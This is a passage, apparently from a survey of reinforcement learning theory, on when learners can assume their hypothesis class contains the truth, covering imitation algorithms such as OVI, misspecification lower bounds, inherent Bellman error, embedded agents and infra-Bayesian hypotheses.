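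Moulin and colleagues tested SPOIL in an artificial environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and seven features. One expert used a simple rule based on the features, and the other was a neural network trained to imitate the first. SPOIL did well with both. Behaviour cloning did much worse with the network expert, even though its policy class contained that expert. The environment was much simpler than the network's policy, and Moulin and colleagues note that the opposite is also common.

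SPOIL also gives some theoretical support to IQ-Learn, a popular imitation method that optimizes nearly the same objective. IQ-Learn finds the best policy for each value function and then searches over value functions, which makes it hard to bound the loss of the policy it returns. On three standard control tasks, the two methods performed about equally well.

The weak point of SPOIL is its assumption that the class contains the values of all the policies the algorithm produces along the way, including bad ones. As with Bellman completeness, a richer class does not necessarily help, because it lets the algorithm produce new policies whose values must also be in the class.

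### The expert's values alone

Write Qᴱ for the expert's value function. If the learner plays first and the expert takes over, the same argument gives

J(π*) − J(π) = sum over h of E[ Qᴱ(xₕ, π*) − Qᴱ(xₕ, π) ],

where the states now come from the learner's own episodes. Only one value function appears, however many policies the learner tries. In exchange, the learner has to know what the expert would do in states that the learner reaches, so it must be able to query the expert.

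OVI, the algorithm of Viano and colleagues, uses this identity and assumes only that 𝓠 contains Qᴱ. It plays the same kind of game as SPOIL, with one complication. The learner's policy now also determines the states on which the algorithm measures its loss. If OVI updated the policy at all steps together, each update would make the earlier data unrepresentative. It therefore learns one step at a time, starting with the first. The distribution of states at step h depends only on the policy for earlier steps, which is already final. At step h, OVI does the following:

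1. It plays the learned policy up to step h in n episodes and asks the expert for an action in each state it reaches there.
2. It starts from uniformly random play at step h and runs K rounds. In each round it finds the function Q in 𝓠 that gives the expert's actions the largest total advantage over the current policy, then multiplies the probability of every action a in state x by exp(ηQ(x, a)) and rescales.
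3. It keeps the average of the K policies.

Suppose there is one state and 𝓠 contains two functions. The correct one gives actions a, b and c the values 1, 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 1. The expert always plays a. Under the correct function, the expert's advantage equals the probability that the learner plays c, while under the wrong one it is negative. OVI therefore picks the correct function in every round and raises the probabilities of a and b equally. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the average policy plays c about 8% of the time after 50 rounds and 0.8% after 500. It plays b as often as a. The expert never plays b, but b has the same value as a, so playing it does not make the learner worse than the expert.

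### The cost in queries

For total rewards between 0 and 1, OVI needs on the order of

H⁵ log A ln(|𝓠|/δ) / ε⁴

expert queries, up to logarithmic factors. If the total reward can be as large as Q_max, the bound grows by a factor of Q_max⁴. With rewards of up to 1 per step, this makes it proportional to H⁹.

The game needs about H² log A/ε² rounds per step. Each policy depends on the functions picked in all earlier rounds, so the logarithm of the number of possible policies grows with the number of rounds. Estimating all their losses accurately enough takes about H² ln|𝓠|/ε² queries for each round, and there are H steps. If 𝓠 is convex, the average of several functions in 𝓠 is also in 𝓠, so the number of policies stays much smaller and the bound falls to order 1/ε².

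For H = 10, two actions, a million functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the expression is about 12 billion. A variant called OVI+ reuses the expert's answers and plays fresh episodes only to find which states the learner visits, which reduces this to about 1.7 million queries. By comparison, cloning a deterministic expert from a class of a million policies takes about 1,400 demonstrations. Viano and colleagues leave open whether the stronger dependence on the horizon is unavoidable for methods based on values.

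This drawback can be acceptable if the policy class would otherwise have to be enormous. In one of their constructions, an exogenous block MDP, the first observation consists of n random bits. Two of the three actions are equally good, and the expert chooses between them by a rule that picks each one for half of the possible observations. All such experts have the same value function, but for n = 20, a policy class containing all of them must have at least 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁵⁵ members. The example shows only that the expert can be hard to represent, since a policy that always plays one of the two good actions would also be optimal.

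If the expert is optimal, OVI never needs a larger class than cloning. The learner can convert each policy in Π into a function that is 1 for the actions the policy might play and 0 for the others, as in the one-step problem. OVI's guarantee holds even if these functions don't include Qᴱ. The conversion can fail if the expert is suboptimal. For example, if an expert plays the better of two actions 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the converted function gives both actions the same value, and a learner using it plays them equally often.

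### Why demonstrations are not enough

An environment with three states shows what goes wrong without queries. From the start state, action a leads to state u and action b leads to state v. In u, both actions give reward 1. In v, one action gives reward 1 and the other gives 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The expert does know, so both first actions have value 1 under its policy, and it always chooses a at the start. A class of two functions that differ only in v is enough to satisfy expert-value realizability.

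The demonstrations never visit v, so they can't show which function is correct. Both functions give a and b the same value at the start, so a policy computed from them plays a and b equally often. It reaches v half the time and picks the wrong action on half of those visits, for an average loss of ¼. Viano and colleagues prove that in a three-state problem every offline method of this type, including SPOIL, can lose at least ¼ however many demonstrations it has. In 500 runs on their construction, SPOIL's average loss stayed constant while OVI's fell to zero.

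Cloning would solve this small problem by copying the expert's first action. But suppose there are N start states, and the action leading to u depends on the start state. Both first actions are still worth 1 to the expert everywhere, so two functions are still enough. But now any offline learner has to guess in the start states it hasn't seen. With 10¹² equally likely start states, a million demonstrations leave almost all of them unseen, and the loss is again about ¼. In general, Viano and colleagues show that offline learners can need on the order of N/ε demonstrations, even with two steps, deterministic transitions and a class of two functions.

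An interactive learner needs one query. It takes arbitrary first actions until it reaches v, asks the expert what to do there, and from then on earns 1 whatever its first action is. It matches the expert's return but visits different states, so the expert's demonstrations are the wrong data for it. Such a small class could not satisfy SPOIL's stronger assumption in this example. A policy that acts at random in v earns only ½ there, so a class containing that policy's values must encode which action leads to v from every start state.

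Good coverage also removes the problem. If the expert is optimal and its demonstrations cover the states that the learner's policies can reach, SPOIL succeeds with expert-value realizability alone, though Viano and colleagues do not consider this easy to satisfy in practice. They also analyse a version of OVI that queries the expert on a mixture of expert and learner episodes. It succeeds if 𝓠 contains either the expert's values or those of all the policies it produces, and it can be run without knowing which condition holds.

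### Experiments with small networks

Viano and colleagues compared OVI with cloning, DAgger and SPOIL on four simple control tasks: CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander and Pendulum. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had two layers of 2 to 64 units. The main comparison used ten expert trajectories for the offline methods, ten rounds of expert labels for the interactive ones, and 50 random seeds.

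With 64 units, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but their performance fell as the networks shrank. OVI did best at every size and still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL generally got worse faster than OVI. Both value-based methods clearly beat the policy-based ones on CartPole and Acrobot, while both interactive methods did best on Pendulum and LunarLander.

These results fit the theory but do not test it closely. Network width is only a proxy for realizability, and a network too small for the expert's policy may also be too small for its values. The experiments used an approximation of OVI, with one policy for all steps and inexact policy updates. This version also worked better when its data included expert trajectories, which the basic version of OVI does not use.

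In a separate artificial environment related to the lower bound, OVI's loss fell much faster than DAgger's. DAgger's trajectories became more like the expert's as it learned, but OVI's did not, as one would expect if OVI matches the expert's return without copying its actions.

### Chains of thought

Language models often write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If only the final answer earns a reward, one can treat the whole response as a single action and use the method of Joshi and colleagues. This method needs few demonstrations, but it has to find the response with the highest weighted reward, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. It also has to update a weight for every reward function in the class.

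OVI divides this search into one choice per token. Each choice involves only the vocabulary, and finding a value function is the kind of optimization problem that neural-network training can solve approximately. But OVI has stronger requirements. The learner's class must contain the expert's value for every partial response, not just the reward for complete ones, and the learner must be able to query the expert. Developers already use process reward models to score partial solutions, and in on-policy distillation a stronger model evaluates responses written by a student model. Viano and colleagues did not test OVI on language models.

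Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) study the same question for students that imitate a policy in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* They first trained experts by reinforcement learning from the student's own base model, so that the student could represent them. On a number puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, students fine-tuned on the expert's responses matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When they instead used a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, as the expert for one of the mathematics sets, the fine-tuned student fell well short of it.

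This comparison did not include on-policy distillation from the stronger model, so it doesn't show that interaction would have closed the gap. The argument for interaction rests on their proof that demonstrations can be insufficient even in one-step problems, because an expert outside the student's class may rarely give the answers the student could learn. Querying the expert about the student's own answers helps if the expert's probabilities agree with the reward, or disagree with it only in ways the student cannot reproduce.

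## What happens when the class is only approximately right?

Suppose the best candidate in the class misses the truth by a small amount ξ, which is its largest error over all states and actions unless stated otherwise. A supervised learner then loses about ξ, but a reinforcement learner can lose many times as much. The multiplier depends on the number of features, the length of the episode or the coverage, and avoiding it can take exponentially many samples.

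### The supervised benchmark

Suppose a function is within ξ of a linear function of d features, and a learner fits a linear function to n examples of it by least squares. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) recalls that under mild conditions the mean squared error is then of order d/n + ξ². With d = 100 and ξ = 0.05, the two terms are equal at 40,000 examples. More data can remove only the first term, but the second is no larger than the squared error of the best linear function.

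This guarantee holds on average over the distribution that produced the examples. A learner that chooses actions needs an accurate prediction for the action it chooses, so a large error on even one action in a million can mislead it.

### Hiding a reward in the misfit

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, return to the binary tree with one rewarding leaf. They give each leaf a feature vector of length 1 and make the vectors nearly orthogonal, so that any two have an inner product between −ξ and ξ. A space of 8 ln(k)/ξ² dimensions has room for k such vectors. For the 2³⁰ leaves of a tree of depth 30, this gives:

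| Largest inner product ξ | Dimensions that are enough |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,662 |
| 0.1 | 16,636 |
| 0.01 | 1.66 million |
| 0 (exactly orthogonal) | 1.07 billion |

With ξ fixed, doubling the dimension squares the number of vectors that fit.

Setting θ to the feature vector of the rewarding leaf approximates the values of all the leaves. The vector's inner product with itself is 1, the rewarding leaf's value, and its inner product with any other leaf's vector is within ξ of 0, that leaf's value. The same approach works at earlier levels, because only one state at each level leads to the reward. The features also approximate Q^π for every policy π, because only that state can have a nonzero value.

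The same features work whichever leaf has the reward, so the learner can't use them to find it. If the values were exactly linear, an empty leaf with features φ would give the learner the equation ⟨φ, θ⟩ = 0, and d independent equations would determine θ. With ξ = 0.1, the learner can conclude only that ⟨φ, θ⟩ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Setting θ to the feature vector of any other leaf satisfies this condition, so the learner has ruled out only one leaf.

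In general, Du and colleagues prove that coming within ½ of the optimum with probability 0.9 takes on the order of

min{ S, 2ᴴ, exp(dξ²/16) }

episodes, where S is the number of states. This holds even if the learner knows all the transitions and nothing is random. The hard features are not exotic, since Du and colleagues show that random unit vectors will almost always do.

### Where the threshold lies

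Lattimore and colleagues ask what the learner can achieve if it accepts a larger loss. They first study a single decision among k actions with noiseless rewards. For a loss ε above

2ξ(1 + √(2d)),

about 4d ln ln d + 16 queries are enough, whatever the features and however many actions there are. In the other direction, a learner that wants a loss t times smaller than ξ√d needs about ½ exp(t²/8) queries for some sets of features, as long as the loss it wants is still larger than ξ. The threshold is therefore at a loss of order ξ√d. For d = 10,000 and ξ = 0.001, where ξ√d is 0.1, the bounds are:

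| Loss the learner accepts | Queries |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | At least 10¹³⁵ |
| 0.005 | At least 2.6 × 10²¹ |
| 0.01 | At least 134,000 |
| Just above 0.285 | 88,829 are enough |

The positive result depends on choosing the queries well. A 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz implies that the learner can find a small set of actions whose features can be combined, with small weights, to give the features of any other action. Least squares then predicts each action's reward as a weighted sum of the observed rewards, and the absolute weights add up to at most √(2d). Errors of up to ξ in the observations therefore shift a prediction by at most ξ√(2d), and the misfit at the predicted action adds up to another ξ. The factor 2 arises because the learner may overestimate the reward of the action it picks and underestimate that of the best one.

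Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, explain why the two results do not conflict. Anyone can produce features with an error of √(8 ln(k)/d) without knowing anything about the rewards, so an error of that size is no evidence that the features are informative. If a few features achieve a much smaller error, they must contain information about the rewards.

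For a target loss of ¼, their lower bound applies if ξ√d is at least √(8 ln k), which is 12.9 for a billion actions. Their upper bound applies if ξ√d is at most 0.01, a limit they chose for simplicity. Lattimore and colleagues' bound raises that limit to about 0.088.

For longer episodes, Lattimore and colleagues assume a generative model and values Q^π that are within ξ of linear for every policy π. The learner alternates between evaluating and improving its policy, as in the exact case. With discounted rewards, its loss is of order

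ξ√d / (1 − γ)²,

and the number of samples is polynomial in d, 1/ξ and 1/(1 − γ). For 100 features and an effective horizon of 10, the multiplier is 1,000, ignoring constants, so a loss of 0.1 requires features that are accurate to 0.0001. Lattimore and colleagues believe that the dependence on the horizon cannot be improved. The assumption about every policy matters, because if only Q* is linear, a generative model can require exponentially many samples even when ξ = 0.

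### Approximate models and policies

For a model class, the consequences depend on how one measures the error. Du and colleagues prove the same exponential lower bound when each transition probability is within ξ of a linear function of the features. This is a weak requirement when there are many states. Suppose an action leads to one of a billion states with equal probability, but the model spreads its probability equally over a billion other states. No probability is off by more than one in a billion, even though the model gives zero probability to every state that can occur.

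Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In this example it is 1. Suppose some model in the class has the right rewards, and its transitions are within ξ of the true ones in total variation at every state and action. Then, by the simulation lemma, its value for any policy is off by at most Hξ, so its optimal policy is at most 2Hξ worse than the true optimal policy. For H = 10 and ξ = 0.005, that is 0.1. When transitions are close to linear in total variation, Du and colleagues point to existing algorithms that tolerate the error and need only polynomially many samples.

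The learner still has to find the good model, and maximum likelihood may reject it. Suppose a model is perfect except that it assigns probability zero to an event whose true probability is 0.001. Among 10,000 transitions, the event almost certainly occurs at least once, and the model's likelihood drops to zero. Cloning has the same weakness when the expert lies outside the class.

A policy class can be hard to learn with even if it contains an optimal policy, so approximate fit is not the main obstacle. Du and colleagues prove that learning can require on the order of min{2ᴴ, 2ᵈ} episodes when an optimal policy is exactly linear in the features and separates the best action from the others by a margin. The guarantees based on spanning capacity, however, hold for any Π, so a misfit increases the learned policy's suboptimality only by the difference in value between an optimal policy and the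 best one in Π.

### Errors that concentrate where they matter

Poor coverage can multiply the misfit too. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies a learner that fits a function to data from one distribution and then uses it under a second, where each state is at most C times as likely as under the first. It shows that if the misfit is ξ, least squares can have a squared error of almost Cξ² under the second distribution, even with unlimited data and a class of two functions.

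For example, let C = 25 and suppose the new distribution contains only states that make up 4% of the data. One candidate is off by 0.1 everywhere, and the other is perfect except on those states:

| | Error on 96% of the data | Error on the other 4% | Mean squared error on the data | Mean squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second candidate | 0 | 0.49 | 0.0096 | 0.24 |

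Least squares picks the second candidate, whose error in use is almost √C = 5 times as large as that of the first.

Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which compares two candidates only on the data points where their predictions differ by at least 3ξ. Each candidate's score is how much worse it fits these points than its strongest rival does, and the method picks the candidate with the lowest score. In the example, the candidates differ by only 0.1 on 96% of the data, so the method ignores those points and picks the first candidate, which fits the rest better.

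Its squared error under the new distribution is at most

17ξ² + a constant × C ln(|𝓕|/δ)/n,

where 𝓕 is the class of functions. A shift in distribution still increases the amount of data the learner needs, but it no longer multiplies the misfit. The remaining factor of √17, about 4.1, is hardly better than the 5 of least squares in the example, but for C = 10,000 least squares can multiply the error by 100. The method needs a candidate that is nearly right everywhere. If the class contained only the second candidate, its average error on the data would still be small, but no method that picks from the class could avoid the large error in use. The search over pairs of functions also appears to be intractable for large classes.

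The same filter works in algorithms that fit Bellman backups. Suppose the value class is realizable and complete up to an error of ξ. With fixed data that cover all policies, the filtered version of the corrected squared loss has a misfit term of order ξ/(1 − γ), whereas the standard guarantee has an additional factor of √C. Online, the filtered version of GOLF has a regret of order

ξHT + H√( C_cov T ln(TH|𝓠|/δ) ln T )

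over T episodes. The average loss therefore approaches order Hξ, without a factor for coverability.

A low Bellman rank is not enough to avoid the factor of √d. In the tree with nearly orthogonal features, the rank, suitably adjusted for misspecification, is of order d, yet an efficient learner has to accept that factor. Assuming low coverability rules out this tree.

### Approximate completeness

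Inherent Bellman error measures how far a value class is from complete. It is the largest distance between the backup of a function in the class and the closest function that the class contains one step earlier:

κ = max over h and f in 𝓠ₕ₊₁, min over g in 𝓠ₕ, of the largest | g(x, a) − (T f)(x, a) |,

where 𝓠ₕ is the class at step h and the last maximum runs over states and actions. (Some authors define it as twice this number.) A complete class has κ = 0. In the two-step example of the second section, adding a wrong function to the class containing Q* produced a backup of 0.6 for action a at the start, where both functions assign 0.8. That class has κ = 0.2, although it contains Q* exactly.

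If the data cover the whole state space, value iteration with linear features loses at most κ times a polynomial in d and H. Online algorithms also have a loss proportional to κ. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study the harder case where fixed data cover only the policy that the learner wants to match. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and has a loss of order

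√κ + 1/√n,

multiplied by a polynomial in d and H and a coverage coefficient. They prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root, even with two steps, two features and four actions. For κ = 0.0001, √κ is 0.01, a hundred times as large.

In a simplified version of their lower bound, the reward at the second step is the second feature plus or minus the first, and the learner can't tell the sign from the data. Two actions have first features of 1 and −1 and second features that are both close to 1. A policy that plays them equally often earns about 1 whatever the sign. A learner that picks the action with the higher second feature earns about 2 or about 0, depending on a difference of order κ between the second features. Changes in the environment too small to violate the bound on κ can therefore reverse its choice and leave it earning about 1 less than the policy that plays both actions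 equally often.

Choosing at random would solve this problem, but the full construction adds a chain of about 1/√κ states in which the advantage of one action grows in steps of κ. The advantage reaches about √κ at the end of the chain, so a learner that still chooses at random there loses about that much. If the learner instead shifts gradually from choosing at random to choosing the better action, its action probabilities must change by about √κ between some pair of neighbouring states. Roughly, the environment can make that change cause a loss of the same size, because the features of neighbouring states differ only by order κ.

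Golowich and Moitra's algorithm makes a similar compromise by adding random noise of size proportional to √κ to its parameters before choosing an action. The noise prevents a tiny change in the features from completely changing the algorithm's behaviour.

In the lower bound, the policy that the data cover is not optimal. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss can be proportional to κ when the data cover an optimal policy. More generally, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes learning from fixed data under misspecification as "poorly understood", because there is still no sharp account, with matching tractable algorithms, of how approximation error, sampling error and coverage combine.

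### The best multiplier for policy evaluation

The best achievable multiplier is known for the simpler task of estimating one given policy's value function from data collected in another way. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári, 2023) defines this multiplier, called the approximation factor, as the learner's error divided by the error of the best linear function. The paper lets the number of samples go to infinity so that only the effect of the misfit remains. The factor is 1 for ordinary least-squares regression with errors averaged over the data distribution.

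The example from the second section with states u and v shows how large it can get. Both states lead to v, half the data come from each, and the linear functions assign θ to u and 2θ to v. Suppose rewards are discounted and the true values are 0.1 in u and −0.1 in v. The best linear function is zero everywhere, with a largest error of 0.1. A standard method, least-squares temporal differences (LSTD), chooses θ so that the temporal-difference errors, weighted by the features, average zero. Here this gives

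θ = (0.3γ − 0.1) / (5 − 6γ).

For γ = 0.8, θ is 0.7, so the estimate for v is 1.4 instead of −0.1. The error is 1.5, or 15 times that of the best linear function. For γ = 0.83, the factor is about 150. At γ = 5/6, LSTD has no solution, and the error in repeated regression stays constant, whereas without discounting it grew by a factor of 1.2 per round.

In general, the smallest singular value σ of a matrix of average feature products takes the place of 5 − 6γ. For features of length at most 1, Amortila and colleagues obtain these factors for the largest error over all states:

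| States in the data | What the learner observes | Best achievable factor |
|---|---|---|
| All | States and features | 1 |
| All | Features only | About 2/(1 − γ) |
| Possibly not all | Either | Of order 1/σ, infinite if σ = 0 |

Each factor describes the hardest environments of its kind. LSTD achieves the last one up to a constant, at least for discount factors above about 0.7 and small σ, so the blow-up is not just a defect of the algorithm.

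If one averages the squared error over the data instead, the factor also depends on how often states in the data lead to states that are rare in the data. The factor is infinite in the two-state example from the section on fixed data, where s leads to t and the reward in t never appears in the data.

When the data do cover every state, the learner can avoid the dependence on σ by treating each distinct feature vector as a separate state and estimating a table of rewards and transitions. In the example, this recovers the true values of u and v. But the number of samples it needs grows with the number of distinct feature vectors, and linear features are meant to avoid that growth.

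## Is the assumption justified?

Realizability is plausible when the learner's class is richer than the environment, as with a large network that learns a computer game. It is almost certainly false for an agent that acts in the open world, because no class of manageable size describes everything there, including the agent itself. Data can sometimes refute the assumption but cannot confirm it. Infra-Bayesianism replaces realizability with the weaker assumption that the class contains a true partial description of the environment, but its guarantees so far cover only fairly simple problems.

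### The case for it

*An Incomplete Theory for RL* considers realizability reasonable in practice because modern networks are so large that their approximation error is plausibly small. This argument supports only approximate realizability, and a sequential learner's loss can be many times the approximation error. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object that guarantees of this kind typically need a good approximation in every state, whereas realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions. For example, a model of a robot's movements may be accurate to a millimetre on carpet but useless on ice.

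Adding candidates never breaks realizability, so a practitioner who doubts the class can enlarge it. But adding candidates can break Bellman completeness. Many of the positive results also need completeness or some other closure condition, so for them a larger class is not necessarily safer. The argument for enlarging the class applies fully only where realizability and coverage together are enough, as they are for model classes or for value classes with a local simulator.

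Theorists also point out that learning can be much harder without the assumption. Agnostic guarantees for policy classes are often exponential in the horizon. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, add that even in supervised learning, some problems that are computationally easy in the realizable case become intractable in the agnostic one. This is a reason to want the assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumption holds, and it isn't a very good reason for policy classes. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* left open whether a realizable policy class is enough when the resets have a low concentrability coefficient, but Li's 2026 lower bound for μ-resets has since shown that the learner can still need exponentially many episodes.

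A better argument for assuming realizability doesn't require it to hold in practice. If a learner fails even though its class contains the truth, the difficulty must come from exploration, missing data or the long horizon. Lower bounds proved under realizability also apply to every learner that assumes less. These points justify the assumption for negative results, but a positive result is less useful if its assumptions are unrealistic.

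### What a larger class costs

Making a finite class rich enough to be realizable may require doubling its size an enormous number of times, so the logarithm of its size can become large even though each doubling adds only 0.69. Suppose the learner has to approximate an unknown function of k inputs between 0 and 1, and knows only that the function has no steep slopes. It can divide the input space into small cubes and store one value for each. To halve the error, it needs 2ᵏ times as many cubes, and the logarithm of the class size grows by at least that factor. With ten inputs, halving the error multiplies the data requirement by more than a thousand.

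For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the logarithm of the class size is about 11 billion. The bound for realizable classification then requires 110 billion examples at ε = 0.1. GOLF's bound for the block MDP with 10 hidden states rises from 3.4 million episodes for a million candidates to about 2 × 10¹⁵. These are upper bounds, and trained networks often need far less data than a count of their weights suggests, so bounds of this form don't explain their success.

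### Checking the assumption against data

In supervised learning, a practitioner doesn't have to know whether the class is realizable. With 10,000 held-out examples, the measured error rate of a classifier is within 0.014 of the true one with 95% probability, so the practitioner can detect a bad classifier. An online learner can estimate a policy's value about as accurately by running it for 10,000 episodes. But if the policy earns 0.6, the learner can't tell whether 0.6 is the best possible, whether the class lacks anything better, or whether it failed to find a better policy in the class.

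With fixed data, even estimating a policy's value is difficult. Importance sampling works for one-step problems, and Jiang and Xie note that companies use it there, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon. Methods based on value functions avoid this but require new assumptions. They also have their own settings, such as the network architecture, which the practitioner must again choose without a held-out score.

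Jiang and Xie consider the simplest case, in which a learner has two functions and one of them is exactly Q^π for the policy under evaluation. The standard methods cannot identify Q^π, even with good coverage, because correcting for double sampling requires another class that contains the backups of both functions. BVFT, the tournament between pairs of candidates, can identify it if the data satisfy a stronger coverage condition.

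A second partial remedy is to run least-squares temporal differences with the two candidates f₁ and f₂ as features. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ must then make the temporal-difference errors of θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ average zero when multiplied by either feature. In the double-sampling example of the second section, f₁ is the true function (0.5; 0, 1) and f₂ the wrong one (0.5; 0.25, 0.75). With enough data, the two conditions become

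0.5 θ₁ + 0.375 θ₂ = 0.5 and 0.375 θ₁ + 0.3125 θ₂ = 0.375.

The only solution is θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, which picks out the true function, whereas minimizing the squared error picked the wrong one. But the method is sensitive to sampling error. The smallest singular value of these equations is about 0.02, so errors in them can grow fiftyfold in the weights. Jiang and Xie write that understanding of this singular value is very limited when the data come from another policy. The value is zero if one feature is redundant, and it changes when the features are rescaled.

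Tests like this can refute realizability. If the equations have a single solution and one of the two candidates is right, the weights must be 1 and 0 in some order. Any other solution shows that both candidates are wrong. More generally, the temporal-difference errors of Q* average zero over every set of state-action pairs in the data. If every candidate in a class clearly violates this on some set, the class does not contain Q*.

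Passing the tests proves much less. Errors of opposite sign can cancel within a set, and no test covers states missing from the data. In the two-function example from the section on fixed data, both candidates pass every test that doesn't separate planted from unplanted states, and the learner doesn't know which states are planted.

A model class is easier to test because the data directly show which transitions occur. But the test may be too strict, since it can reject a class over details, such as background flicker, that don't affect the reward.

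### An agent inside its environment

In *Embedded World-Models*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a more basic objection. If an agent is part of the world, an exact model of that world has to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. An agent can't fit a complete copy of itself into its own memory and still have room for the rest of the world. It might instead store a short description, such as the laws of physics and the initial conditions, but then it couldn't work out most of the consequences. The guarantees for model classes, however, assume that the learner can compute the probability of each observation under each candidate model.

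A Bayesian learner can predict nearly as well as its best candidate even if none of its candidates is true. Suppose a candidate has a prior weight of one in a million. The learner's prediction is a weighted average over all candidates, so it gives any sequence of observations at least a millionth of the probability that this candidate gives it. The learner's total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds the candidate's by at most ln(10⁶), about 13.8, however long the sequence is and whatever produces it.

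This doesn't make its beliefs accurate. According to MIRI's essay, the posterior can oscillate forever and the probabilities may be miscalibrated. Suppose a learner treats a sequence as flips of a coin with an unknown bias, but the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 31 flips it has seen 21 heads and puts the chance of another head at two thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails, which lowers its estimate to about one third, and the 64 flips after that are all heads.

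The bound on predictions also doesn't apply to actions. The usual theoretical ideal of an agent is AIXI, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the known optimality results for its actions all assume realizability.

Other agents can make the assumption contradictory, not just unrealistic. If a road crew looks at the learner's map of an unfinished road and then builds the road somewhere else, no map can be right. A similar problem arises in a game if each of two players assumes that the other chooses actions with fixed probabilities. A player who learns changes those probabilities, so if both learn, both are wrong. A larger class helps only if it also contains the strategies that learn well against opponents from that class. Finding a natural and general class of this kind is known as the grain-of-truth problem.

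For idealized agents, a hypothesis class can contain its own learners without contradiction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Their hypotheses include all computable universes, as well as universes that contain other agents of the same type. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that consult the oracle, and that randomizes where a definite answer would lead to a paradox. No real agent has the computing power this requires. On the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy says that such agents also have to agree in advance on the type of oracle and prior, which she considers a strange requirement.

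The strength of the objection depends on the class and the environment. It is strongest for model classes, because Q* can be simple even when the dynamics are not. In the two-step example of the first section, a single policy was optimal under all six models. But if the environment contains other learners that change their behaviour between episodes, the transition probabilities change too, and there is no fixed Q* for a class to contain. The objection is much weaker for an Atari game, because the original console had 128 bytes of working memory and a modern computer can easily hold an exact model of it.

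### Worlds too big to learn once

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024) reached a related conclusion from their big world hypothesis, which holds that in many problems the environment is vastly larger than the agent. They think more computing power wouldn't change this, partly because the world includes other agents and their computers, which grow as well. They conclude that an agent in a big world should keep adapting instead of searching for one final answer. Earlier work often modelled the agent's limitation by capping its capacity. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) call such caps ad hoc and describe a setting in which an agent of any capacity is limited because it is part of its environment.

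Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 1 at each step and the other gives 0, and the rewards swap about every thousand steps for reasons too complicated for the agent to represent. An agent that settles on one action earns about half of the possible reward. An agent that switches whenever its action stops giving a reward misses the reward on only about one step in a thousand, although it never learns what causes the swaps.

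The switching rule is a simple policy that depends on the last action and reward, so a policy class that contains it is close to realizable. The big-world argument therefore doesn't show that every useful class leaves out the truth. It is a stronger objection to the theory's usual goal, which is to find one good policy and then stop learning.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for environments that no candidate describes completely. A hypothesis M is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. (In the simplest version it is a closed convex set, which statisticians call a credal set.) Let M(π) be the distributions over episodes that M allows if the agent follows policy π. The agent judges the policy by its worst case,

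v_M(π) = min over P in M(π) of the expected total reward under P,

and picks the policy for which this is highest.

On AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of a sequence in which only every second bit is predictable. Suppose all even-numbered bits are 0, while the odd ones may follow no computable rule. One infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which the even bits are certain to be 0, which leaves the odd bits completely open. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too, and a Bayesian agent can only use probabilities it can compute. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity.

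To see the effect on decisions, let the agent bet on each bit, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, or pass. A worst-case agent with this hypothesis bets on 0 at even positions and passes at odd ones. For comparison, take a Bayesian agent that also knows the even bits but treats the odd ones as flips of a coin with unknown bias. It bets on whichever odd value has been more frequent so far, or on 1 if there is a tie. After 1,000 bits, their winnings are:

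| How the odd bits arise | Bayesian agent | Worst-case agent |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent predicts the Bayesian agent's bet and picks the opposite | 500 − 500 = 0 | 500 |
| Independently, with a 60% chance of a 1 | Nearly 600 | 500 |

In the first row the Bayesian agent never recovers, because the opponent keeps the two odd values almost equally frequent.

The second row shows how much value the agent loses by being cautious. The agent can recover most of this loss by also considering a narrower hypothesis, under which each odd bit has at least a 60% chance of being 1. Its worst-case value is 600. If both hypotheses are true, the benchmark for the agent in the learning guarantees is the higher of the two values.

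Infra-Bayesianism thus weakens realizability but still requires some set in the class to contain the truth. Including the hypothesis that allows everything always meets this requirement, but the worst-case value under that hypothesis is the lowest possible reward, so the guarantee is trivial.

### Updating without changing one's mind

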